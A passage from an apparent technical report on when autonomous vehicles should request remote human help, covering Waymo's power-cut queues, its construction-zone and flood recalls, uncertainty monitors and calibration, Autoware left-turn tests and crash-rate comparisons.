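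Each vehicle was travelling at about 120 km/h when it sent its request, with a path for only the next 200 m, which it would cover in six seconds. A participant who was busy with another vehicle could easily take longer than that, and a vehicle without a path would stop and hold up the traffic behind it. This is a good reason to request help well before a construction zone instead of at its entrance.

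The experiment probably overstates the benefit of approval, because the vehicle always offered at least one correct path and participants never had to recognise that every option was bad. Participants were also young, with an average age of 24, and the researchers deliberately left out latency. Newcastle University (2024) reports related research in which distraction and multitasking made remote drivers slower to respond and worse at making decisions. Those drivers had to take the controls, but an agent with four open requests is also multitasking.

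### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

At traffic lights that were out, some cars waited for an agent to confirm it was safe to proceed. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, the number of requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, adding to congestion on already disorderly streets. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

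The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those eleven hours, an average of almost two each. Waymo points out that not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Some cars were stuck in traffic or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, for example.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Employees or others had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases (at most 63), and Waymo knows of two in which first responders moved it. Some of the cars that drove on may still have needed remote help, because the 96% would include a car that waited four minutes for an agent's confirmation and then drove through the junction.

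The delay arose because hundreds of cars encountered the same uncertainty at these junctions on the same afternoon. It could have happened even if each decision was easy, and most agents could probably recognise a dark traffic signal within seconds.

### How many agents are enough?

In ordinary conditions, one agent can serve many vehicles. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Assuming each request takes 20 seconds, one agent can answer three a minute and all 70 can answer 210. Even if agents did nothing else, that would allow each vehicle an average of only one request every 14 minutes or so.

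This works as long as requests are independent of one another. If each of the 3,000 vehicles sends one request an hour at a random time, the average is 50 requests a minute. Some minutes will bring 60 or 70, but 210 would be practically impossible. In a power cut, the vehicles have the same reason to send requests at the same time, so the average is little help in predicting the peak.

Now suppose all 829 cars are in the blackout at once and each sends a request every three minutes. That makes about 276 requests a minute, but the 70 agents can answer only 210, so the queue initially grows by 66 a minute. The queue eventually stops growing because cars waiting for an answer don't drive to another dark signal and send another request.

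In this example, each car drives for 160 seconds between requests and gets its answer in 20 seconds if no car is ahead of it, so a full cycle takes three minutes. Once a queue has formed, the agents answer 210 requests a minute and need 829 / 210, or about 3.95 minutes, to serve every car once. The extra 57 seconds is the average wait. At any moment, about 200 cars are waiting and another 70 are being served.

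Small changes have large effects once the agents are fully occupied:

| Assumption | Agents' capacity per minute | Average wait for an agent | Cars in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car asks every 10 minutes, 20 s per answer | 210 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Each car asks every 3 minutes, 20 s per answer | 210 | 57 s | About 200 |
| The same driving time between requests, 30 s per answer | 140 | 165 s | About 385 |

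In the last row, adding ten seconds to each answer almost triples the wait. A car would then be stopped for more than three minutes in total, long enough to count as one of the stops Waymo had to report. The first row may explain why the early afternoon went smoothly, since 829 cars that each send a request every ten minutes produce only 83 requests a minute.

These figures illustrate how a queue forms and do not reconstruct that evening. The 829 cars may not all have been in the area at the same time. The figure of 70 agents is worldwide for February 2026, not the number on duty that night, and those agents also had to serve other cities. The time per answer and the interval between requests are assumptions, and outsiders cannot replace them with real values while all seven companies decline to say how often humans step in.

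Hiring more agents would help if they could answer quickly. If each request took 20 seconds, 92 agents could handle 276 requests a minute. But participants in Schrank and colleagues' experiment, who had to choose the gap at a failed signal, took one to two minutes per trial. If each request took one minute, the same demand would require 276 agents, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

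After the power cut, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can act before a long queue forms. The company can also now mark a region as being without power. This gives the cars more context and they send fewer requests, so one decision about the region replaces hundreds of separate confirmations.

With the second change, cars rely less on approval at each junction and more on their own judgement, using information people have provided in advance. This suits a power cut because the same information applies to many junctions and usually stays true for a while. But power often returns to one neighbourhood before another, and outdated information could mislead every car in the region at once, so the cars still have to check each signal as they approach it.

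## Does the vehicle know when to ask?

The Waymo cars that waited at dark signals during the San Francisco power cut had at least detected a problem and asked about it. A vehicle that misreads a scene without detecting a problem sends no request, so the skill and speed of the remote agents make no difference. People monitoring the fleet are unlikely to make up for this. When a vehicle had not asked for help, Bogg and Birrell's participants left it alone 94% of the time.

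A vehicle whose operating limits exclude construction zones has to recognise that it is approaching one, and a vehicle that decides for itself with human advice has to recognise when advice would be useful. Requiring approval for every manoeuvre of a certain kind avoids this problem for turns and lane changes, because the vehicle plans them itself and can ask beforehand, whether or not it is in doubt. The same rule fails for construction zones when the vehicle misses a closure, because it treats the road ahead as ordinary and does not ask.

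### Detecting doubt while driving

A runtime monitor is software that checks, during the trip, whether the vehicle's decisions are still reliable. The simplest kind compares current conditions with the operational design domain (ODD). Rain, the speed limit and the strength of the data connection are fairly easy to measure, but the monitor has to warn before conditions leave the ODD. If the ODD allows up to 2.5 mm of rain an hour and the rate is rising by 0.5 mm an hour every minute, a warning at 1.5 mm an hour gives the vehicle two minutes to leave the road.

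"No construction" is a much harder condition to monitor. The vehicle usually has no separate sensor for construction zones and relies on the same software that has to detect the traffic cones. If that software misses the cones, the monitor will report that the vehicle is within its limits.

Another kind of monitor compares several predictions of the same thing. A developer might train five copies of a model from different random starting points and have each estimate the probability that the lane ahead is open. If the estimates are 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30%, their average is 68%, and the wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine how to interpret this scene. If all five copies give 68%, the scene itself is probably ambiguous, and a closer look should help more than further training. The vehicle has a reason to ask for approval in both cases. But copies trained on the same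 recordings tend to make the same mistakes. If the recordings include very few closed ramps, all five copies may estimate a 99% probability that a closed ramp is open.

A monitor can also look for scenes unlike anything in the training data. The software reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features, and measures how far they are from the training average. In a simple version, the distance is

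d² = Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the value of one feature in the current image, mᵢ is its average in training and sᵢ is its usual variation. The vehicle raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold.

Developers have to choose that threshold carefully, because if 1% of ordinary scenes exceed it, a vehicle that checks one scene a second will raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images, but a rate per image that looks low in a paper can produce too many alarms over a day's driving. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A lorry carrying a carnival float may set off the alarm, while a closed freeway lane may not, because its cones and asphalt look ordinary.

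### A worked example of calibration

The most direct sign of uncertainty is the software's own confidence score, if that score is accurate. A model's scores are accurate, or "calibrated", when predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Suppose a developer tests a car on 10,000 recorded scenes with cones near its lane (all figures in this example are invented). In every scene, the software classified the lane as open, and reviewers later determined whether it was. The car contacts a remote agent whenever its confidence is below 99%, roughly the level it required before driving through the gap between two rows of cones.

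| Software's confidence | Scenes | Lane actually open | Lane actually closed | Does the car ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 500 | 340 (68%) | 160 | Yes |
| 90% | 1,500 | 1,275 (85%) | 225 | Yes |
| 97% | 2,000 | 1,860 (93%) | 140 | Yes |
| 99.5% | 6,000 | 5,880 (98%) | 120 | No |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of scenes, is only about 2.5 percentage points. But the car drives into 120 of the 645 closed lanes without asking, a missed-detection rate of 19%. The developer would have expected only 30 such mistakes in the last row, where confidence is 99.5%. The car also asks for approval at 3,475 of the 9,355 open lanes, a false-alarm rate of 37%.

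A developer can correct the overconfidence with temperature scaling. The software calculates a raw score s for each scene and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 5.3 becomes 99.5%. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, which the developer chooses to fit the test results. Dividing by 1.36 turns 99.5% into 98% and 97% into 93%, which match the real rates.

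The confidence figures are now accurate, but all 6,000 scenes have the same score, so the car still cannot tell the 120 closed lanes from the 5,880 open ones. It will ask about every scene if the threshold stays at 99%, and will drive into the same 120 closed lanes as before if the developer lowers the threshold to 97%. Calibration helps the developer predict how many confident mistakes the car will make. To avoid them, the car needs new evidence, such as a closer view or an entry in a closure feed.

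The correction may also stop working when conditions change. A developer who fits it to daytime scenes in Phoenix has little reason to trust it at night in San Francisco, where crews may place cones differently.

### Recall 26E035

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones, number 26E035, involved closures that its software did not recognise. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, cars drove past ramp closure signs in six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting about them on 20 April, and those meetings led to the first freeway restrictions.

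The seven Bay Area cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes on 18 May. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes an earlier post in which Slade described the car swerving around large trucks and speeding away from police.

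If the car was repeatedly changing its plan, a monitor could detect that kind of disagreement. But this is one frightened passenger's impression, and a car can also swerve when its software assigns high confidence to the maneuver. Waymo did not state in the filing whether any of the 13 cars requested remote help.

The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. The company's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with a fifth-generation driving system that could operate on freeways without a driver. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that the events had caused no collisions or injuries.

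Waymo says that in the Bay Area events its software failed to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company does not name those hazards or say how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

A car that does not recognise a construction zone has no trigger for requesting human approval, though a better monitor might provide one. A car that gives priority to another hazard may have detected every cone correctly. Suppose its planner assigns a penalty of 50 to staying behind a lorry that is braking hard and 20 to driving between cones. The car will drive between the cones even if it has identified the lane as closed with complete certainty. Measuring uncertainty would not help, because the error is in how the planner ranks the two dangers.

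A rule that the car must get approval before crossing a line of cones would cover this case, because it applies regardless of the car's level of uncertainty. But a car trying to avoid a braking lorry at freeway speed has no time to wait for an answer, so the developer has to correct the penalties beforehand.

Waymo only outlined the remedy in its first recall filing on 17 June, but gave more detail in the amended filing of 2 July. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car "may be" in one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and reduce the risk of cars entering them.

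The last part of the remedy is "more Remote Assistance capability in the event an AV enters a freeway construction zone". This help comes after the car has entered the zone, so it is closer to rescue than to approval. It could still help the car get safely away from workers and reversing trucks. But someone first has to know that the car is there, and Waymo does not explain whether the car requests this help or staff can start it themselves.

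Slowing down for a suspected construction zone is probably the most useful part of this approach for handling uncertainty. The car can respond before its software has confirmed the zone, and the lower speed gives it more time to gather sensor data and, if necessary, request human approval.

Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June. It began returning them to freeways on 25 June, but evidently not everywhere, since Barmann reported on 30 July that they would be back on Bay Area freeways within days.

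### A flood the car detected

Another Waymo recall in 2026 concerned a car that did detect the hazard. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

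In its filing of 6 May, Waymo reported a defect in 3,791 vehicles, which "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water on a faster road. Detecting the water gives them reason for doubt, but slowing down is too weak a response.

Slowing down is often a sensible response to mild doubt, because it reduces the harm from a mistake and has little downside if the doubt was unfounded. Deep water is an exception, because even a slow car can float away. The table gives some assumed losses, in arbitrary units.

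| Action | Loss if the water is deep | Loss if the water is shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going at full speed | 1,000 | 5 |
| Slow down and continue | 900 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 10 |

If the chance of deep water is 5%, the average loss is about 46 for slowing down and 9.5 for stopping. Slowing down is the best choice only when that chance is below about 1%. A car can therefore estimate the risk accurately and still do the wrong thing if its developer has set the threshold for stopping too high.

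Stopping would also have given the car time to contact a remote agent, and flood water usually stays long enough for an answer to be useful. But agents cannot easily judge the depth of brown water from a video feed, so they should probably refuse approval unless they have other evidence.

As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its cars' maps and weather controls on the day of the event to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operating limits using information from outside the car, so in most cases Waymo did not have to rely on the car to recognise the water or on an agent to intervene. The final remedy was still under development, and NHTSA asked the company to describe it in an amended report. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) links to a report that Waymo had also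 suspended its Atlanta service because of floods.

### More closed lanes in the autumn

The June software did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered them eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). After the update, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

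Reports give different dates for those last three entries, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) puts them on 5 November, before the update, while Rivers gives 9 November. The later date is more likely, because the recall notice places the entries after the update and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, says they happened the previous week. If so, the same mistake happened again within three days of the update.

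Rivers reports that a day later, a car met California Highway Patrol officers who were slowing all the traffic behind them in a rolling roadblock. The car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) places this on Highway 280 in San Francisco. A monitor that detects cones and closure signs would have missed this closure because it was made up of moving police cars.

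California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 entries. It did not yet have a final remedy and kept the cars off freeways nationwide in the meantime.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in April and May and 11 times in the autumn. To tell whether the June software helped, we would also need to know how far the cars drove on freeways in each period and how many closures they met.

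Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over its cars' behaviour at junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If an officer tells a car to wait and then disappears from view, the instruction still applies, and the car's confidence that it can go should fall. Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

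### The cost of asking more often

Having vehicles ask whenever they have the slightest doubt could help with closures they would otherwise misread, but it could also produce many false alarms, because such closures are rare compared with ordinary road.

Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres on freeways and its monitor makes one check per kilometre. Twenty of those kilometres contain a closure that the cars would otherwise enter. The detection and false-alarm rates in the table are assumed.

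| Monitor setting | Closures caught | Closures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, false alarm in 0.1% of checks | 18 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Catches 98%, false alarm in 1% of checks | 19.6 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

With the more sensitive setting, the fleet raises more than 5,000 extra false alarms for each additional closure it catches. Remote agents would have to answer them all, and they can handle only a limited number at once. An agent who sees hundreds of harmless requests for each real one may also start approving requests without looking closely.

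The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the car does while it waits. If it stops for one minute in a freeway lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, 25 vehicles will come up behind it, and their drivers will not expect a stationary car. Ten thousand such stops would be more dangerous than many of the mistakes they were meant to prevent. A car that slows from 65 to 55 mph and keeps driving loses only about ten seconds per mile.

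Slowing down also makes it easier to get an answer in time. At 65 mph, a car covers 145 m during a five-second reply and needs another 140 m to stop at 3 m/s². It must therefore detect a possible closure from about 285 m away to be able to stop before reaching it if the answer is "no". At 55 mph, about 225 m is enough. On a freeway, the car should probably slow slightly at the first sign of doubt, send the request while still moving, and stop only if the evidence gets worse or no answer comes. On a quiet street, where it can pull over safely, it can stop and ask much sooner.

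To find out whether its cars ask for help often enough, a company needs a separate list of closures, perhaps from road agencies' records, so it can check what the cars did at each one. Reviewing the cars' requests is not enough, because a car that is confidently wrong does not make one. If the company reviewed 300 randomly chosen closures and found that no car had entered one without asking, it could be 95% confident that the true rate of such entries was below 1%. In the filing for recall 26E035, Waymo counts the closures its cars entered, but not the closures they recognised or the times they slowed for one that did not exist, so outsiders cannot calculate its missed-detection rate or its false-alarm rate. According to KQED, California will keep its ban in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, which gives the state a good opportunity to ask for both rates.

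## Is the type of manoeuvre the right thing to classify?

A regulator that wanted the same two rates for turns would first have to decide which turns to count. The simplest rule is based on the type of manoeuvre and requires human approval for every unprotected left turn. An inspector can search a vehicle's logs for left turns made without approval, and two companies will mostly agree on what a left turn is. But the rule doesn't account for conditions, which can make the same turn trivial at noon on an empty street and dangerous in rain behind a parked truck.

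A rule could instead classify the situation and require approval only when, for example, the road is wet or the vehicle's sensors cover less than 80 m of the oncoming lane. It could also require approval when the vehicle's estimate of the current risk exceeds a threshold. In principle, this option follows the danger most closely, but it is the hardest to audit because the estimate comes from the software under inspection and may be poorly calibrated.

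Rules and lists often mix these approaches. The taxonomy of 21 behaviours by Shinde and colleagues lists manoeuvres but also raises the minimum gap for a left turn when visibility is low. German law focuses mainly on the situation, since the technical supervisor's approval matters when the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule.

The best approach depends on how unevenly the danger is spread within one type of manoeuvre. Suppose a fleet makes a million unprotected left turns a year. Of these, 990,000 each carry a one in a million chance of a crash. The other 10,000, on fast roads with a blocked view, each carry a one in 2,000 chance. The fleet can expect about six crashes a year, five of them from the riskiest 1% of turns. The table compares three rules for this invented fleet.

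| When the vehicle must ask | Hard turns covered | Easy turns covered | Requests | Expected crashes among the turns covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every unprotected left turn | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 6.0 |
| In listed conditions, such as rain or a fast road | 95% | 20% | 207,500 | 4.9 |
| When its own risk estimate is high | 80% | 1% | 17,900 | 4.0 |

At the $3 per request assumed earlier, the first rule costs $3 million a year and the last about $54,000. The last rule also misses a fifth of the hard turns, and the company may not find out which ones until something goes wrong. If every turn were equally dangerous, there would be no riskier turns for the list of conditions or the risk estimate to identify, and the simple rule would be as good as any other.

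### Ninety-one versions of one left turn

Tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, provide some evidence of how much danger varies within a manoeuvre. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it through 14 kinds of simulated traffic encounter, including an unprotected left turn.

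They built most of these tests in three steps. First they reduced the encounter to two numbers. For the left turn, these were the oncoming car's speed and distance when it entered the junction. Next they used recordings of real traffic to find how hard people brake and accelerate in such encounters. Finally they graded each combination of speed and distance by the gentlest braking or acceleration that would avoid a collision.

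For the left turn, cases that required braking at 0.33 to 2.37 m/s² were low-risk. Medium risk went up to 4.18 m/s² and high risk up to 7.06 m/s², roughly the limit for tyres on a dry road. Accelerating out of the way had a separate scale. The researchers discarded trivial and impossible cases and selected more of the remaining ones from the high-risk end.

This gave them 91 left turns. Autoware attempted each one three times, because both the software and the simulator vary from run to run. One collision in any run meant failing the manoeuvre.

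Autoware failed, with seven collisions in 273 runs (2.6%), all in five of the 91 cases. All seven runs began with a time to collision between 0.40 and 1.11 seconds. The software braked at once, but its average deceleration was only 1.85 to 2.68 m/s². In the tightest case, it started 1.4 m from the area where the paths crossed. Stopping in that distance from its usual turning speed of 3.6 m/s takes a deceleration of about 4.7 m/s², so harder braking could probably have prevented even that collision.

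In most of the other 266 runs, Autoware was extremely cautious. One measure compares the shortest time to collision during the encounter with what a reference driver would achieve by braking immediately or after 1.5 seconds. On this measure, 245 runs (92%) were "ultra-conservative". In 221 runs, Autoware reached the crossing point at least five seconds after the oncoming car had left it. The 92% figure slightly overstates its caution. When Liu and colleagues graded the approach by whichever measure rated it least cautious, 66% of all runs were ultra-conservative and 10% were aggressive.

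The initial time to collision separated the dangerous runs from the rest. Every collision, and every near miss in which the two cars passed the crossing point less than 1.5 seconds apart, began with a time to collision of 1.64 seconds or less. Whenever Autoware had more time than that, it crossed at least 4.2 seconds after the other car. The danger in this manoeuvre was therefore concentrated in a small set of situations, as in the invented fleet.

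But a remote agent could not have used that number, because the situation became dangerous less than two seconds before the cars would meet. Correcting the braking is the better remedy in this case.

The tests also left out many of the ways real left turns differ from one another. The simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every other road user, and the tests assumed daytime and fair weather. The results therefore show how timing changes the danger, but not how rain or a parked truck does. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases, so 2.6% is not an estimate of how often Autoware would crash when turning left on a real street.

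Excessive caution in this manoeuvre dates back to at least 2019, when researchers filmed an experimental Level 3 car called TEASY 3 at a junction in Braunschweig, Germany. Junghans, Krauns and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of safety and kinematic patterns of automated vehicles turning left*, compared 27 of its left turns across oncoming traffic with 70 by human drivers at about the same times of day. After the last oncoming car had cleared the crossing point, the automated car typically took 6.35 seconds to reach it, while the human drivers took 1.73 seconds.

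TEASY 3, a prototype automated vehicle, never turned left through a gap in the oncoming traffic. The longest gap it refused was about eight seconds, two more than American road designers allow for crossing two lanes. Junghans and colleagues attribute the refusals to high safety demands and the limited range of the vehicle's sensors. The software also treated all the oncoming lanes as occupied if there was a car in any of them. We can infer little about cars in service today from one prototype at one junction, but a rule that counted only dangerous left turns would have recorded no problem with this vehicle.

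### Danger outside the list

Autoware's other results make it harder to draw up a list of risky manoeuvres. The table shows the eight encounters it failed and one it passed.

| Encounter | Runs | Runs with a collision | Was Autoware turning or merging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78.8% | No |
| Oncoming car drifts into its lane | 153 | 71.2% | No |
| Oncoming car turns left in front of it | 297 | 55.6% | No |
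| Another car merges into the roundabout | 222 | 45.9% | No |
| Right turn | 111 | 32.4% | Yes |
| Merge into a roundabout | 120 | 6.7% | Yes |
| Another car turns right in front of it | 216 | 2.8% | No |
| Unprotected left turn | 273 | 2.6% | Yes |
| Another car cuts in | 108 | 0% | No |

The unprotected left turn had the lowest collision rate of the eight failures. The rate for the right turn, which is rarely listed among risky manoeuvres, was about 12 times as high. In the four worst encounters, Autoware was following its lane when another road user did something dangerous. It neither left its lane nor turned onto another road, so a rule based on UN Regulation 171's definition of a manoeuvre would not have required approval for its actions in any of the four.

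These rates should be interpreted carefully because each encounter had its own mix of easy and hard cases. The difference between passing and failing can also be small. If Autoware's true collision rate in cut-ins were 2.6%, it would still have about a 6% chance of completing 108 runs without a collision, assuming the runs were independent.

In these results, the estimated risk level was also an imperfect predictor of collisions. When an oncoming car turned left in front of it, Autoware collided in 61% of the high-risk runs, 65% of the medium-risk runs and 41% of the low-risk runs. In a low-risk case, a driver could avoid the collision with gentle braking or acceleration, but Autoware often continued at 5 m/s and either began braking more than two seconds after the other car started to turn or never braked.

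The grades describe how hard a situation would be for a competent driver, but Autoware had a weakness that made easy situations dangerous. A regulator who based a rule on the physics of the scene would also miss such a weakness. Finding one requires testing the particular software, and an update may remove it or add another.

In another encounter, the grades worked well. When a car in the next lane drifted partly into Autoware's lane, Autoware kept an "aggressively" small share of the original gap, or none, in 36 of 45 high-risk runs, 19 of 33 medium-risk runs and none of the 30 low-risk runs. It had no collisions.

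In this test and the cut-in test, the other driver moved over. Autoware itself needed to change lanes only when an oncoming car drifted into its path, and it did not steer aside in any of those 153 runs. None of the 14 encounters involved a lane change in dense traffic or a construction zone. A good score at responding to cut-ins is weak evidence of how well a vehicle can move into a gap itself.

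Liu and colleagues tested two of the encounters on a real track with a Tesla running its supervised driving system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). A dummy car turned left in front of the Tesla in one, and a dummy child crossed away from a crosswalk in the other. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each. Ten passes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, but even that is below Autoware's collision rate, which was more than half in both encounters. A list based on Autoware's weaknesses would probably not suit the Tesla.

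A second kind of test can find problems that nobody thought to list. Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of a route with signals, roundabouts and an unprotected left turn, among cars that behaved dangerously more often than they would in real life. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

On one lap, Autoware had a green light to turn left but stopped and blocked the traffic behind it. It had predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals. The left-turn test could not reveal this fault because the only other vehicle was oncoming. Simulation tests are good for exposing faults and comparing versions of the software, but they are only as realistic as their simulated drivers and sensors, so they cannot establish how safe a service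 is on the road.

### Crash rates by type of crash

The best evidence for that is how often vehicles crash in service. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group that insurers fund. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time, and people drove about 222 billion in the same urban areas. Neither total includes freeways, which the driverless cars did not yet use.

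During those years, Waymo had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers often didn't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They included the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash rate. In the table, a ratio of 0.32 means Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

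| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Head-on | 3 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.45 (0.14–1.38) |
| Hit another car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
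| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Any injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

T-bone and angle crashes are the closest category here to junction crashes, and the whole interval for them is well below 1. An earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million Waymo miles and found its largest reduction in junction crashes between vehicles. These results make it unlikely that Waymo's good average masks a serious problem at junctions.

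The table has no row for lane changes, and sideswipes are a poor substitute. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that driverless cars were stationary in 65% of their sideswipes with vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. The stationary cars were not changing lanes. Similarly, a T-bone crash may involve a Waymo turning left, or one driving straight on when somebody runs a red light. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

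Where the cars drove may also matter. Waymo's crash rate was 1.56 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.10 in Phoenix, but these rates are based on 25 and 31 crashes, so the difference could be due to chance.

The comparison is also with the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that a rate below this average does not by itself make a vehicle safe. The injury rate is low partly because nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside.

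### Crashes per mile and crashes per turn

Even perfect crash categories would not show how risky a single manoeuvre is, because the rates are per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 left-turn crashes over some distance and a robotaxi fleet has 20 over the same distance. The fleet's left-turn crash rate per mile is 80% lower, but if its route planner avoids left turns and it makes only a fifth as many, its cars are as likely to crash at each turn as human drivers are. If it makes a tenth as many, its cars are twice as likely to crash at each turn.

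To settle this, a company would have to publish how many unprotected left turns its cars make. Cruise did so once, when it reported one crash of a particular kind in more than 123,560 turns. A fair comparison also requires the same count for human drivers, which police crash records do not contain. Even then, the count would have to be broken down by conditions, since the invented fleet averages six crashes per million turns overall but 500 per million on its hard turns.

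Jang compares the share of crashes that each type makes up, which requires no mileage data and so can include companies that do not publish theirs. In driverless operation from 2021 to 2024, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share for human-driven vehicles, depending on the definition of a reportable crash.

A language model sorted the written crash reports by type for this study, and Jang could not directly check how well it identified turns across traffic. As a cruder test, Jang counted every crash with another vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. On that count, the ratio was 0.57 to 0.76 in the main comparisons, but it rose above 1 after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the places where automated vehicles drive. The result is fairly persuasive, but it depends partly on how the model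 sorted the reports.

A small share could also mean that the driverless cars turn left safely, that they rarely turn left, or that they have more crashes of other kinds. The last explanation seems the least likely for Waymo's cars, because their overall crash rate is low, but shares alone are not enough to distinguish between the first two.

One older study does separate the manoeuvre from the conditions. As Jang describes it, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. The automated and assisted vehicles were less likely to have an accident in most matched scenarios, but they were 5.25 times as likely as human-driven vehicles to have one at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely when turning. Both the lighting and the manoeuvre were therefore associated with higher relative risk, and the increase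 was larger for lighting. Because the data mix driverless cars with driver assistance, these figures should not be applied to robotaxis.

Crash rates also become outdated as the software and the fleet change. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025. That is more than three times the distance that Teoh and colleagues studied. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that Waymo has made its cars more assertive, which one of its directors called "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco. A more assertive car presumably accepts shorter gaps, so the record of a more cautious version may not reflect how the current one turns left.

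### Tesla's turns and wrong-way lane changes

Defect reports can reveal faults that don't show up in a good average. In October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD, a Level 2 system, in about 2.9 million vehicles. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations with the system engaged. Fourteen involved a crash or fire, and 23 people were injured.

The reports fell mostly into two groups. In the first, cars entered junctions on a red light, sometimes after stopping for it. NHTSA counted 18 complaints, one media report and six crashes of this kind. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Because they recurred there, the problem was with the place as much as with the manoeuvre.

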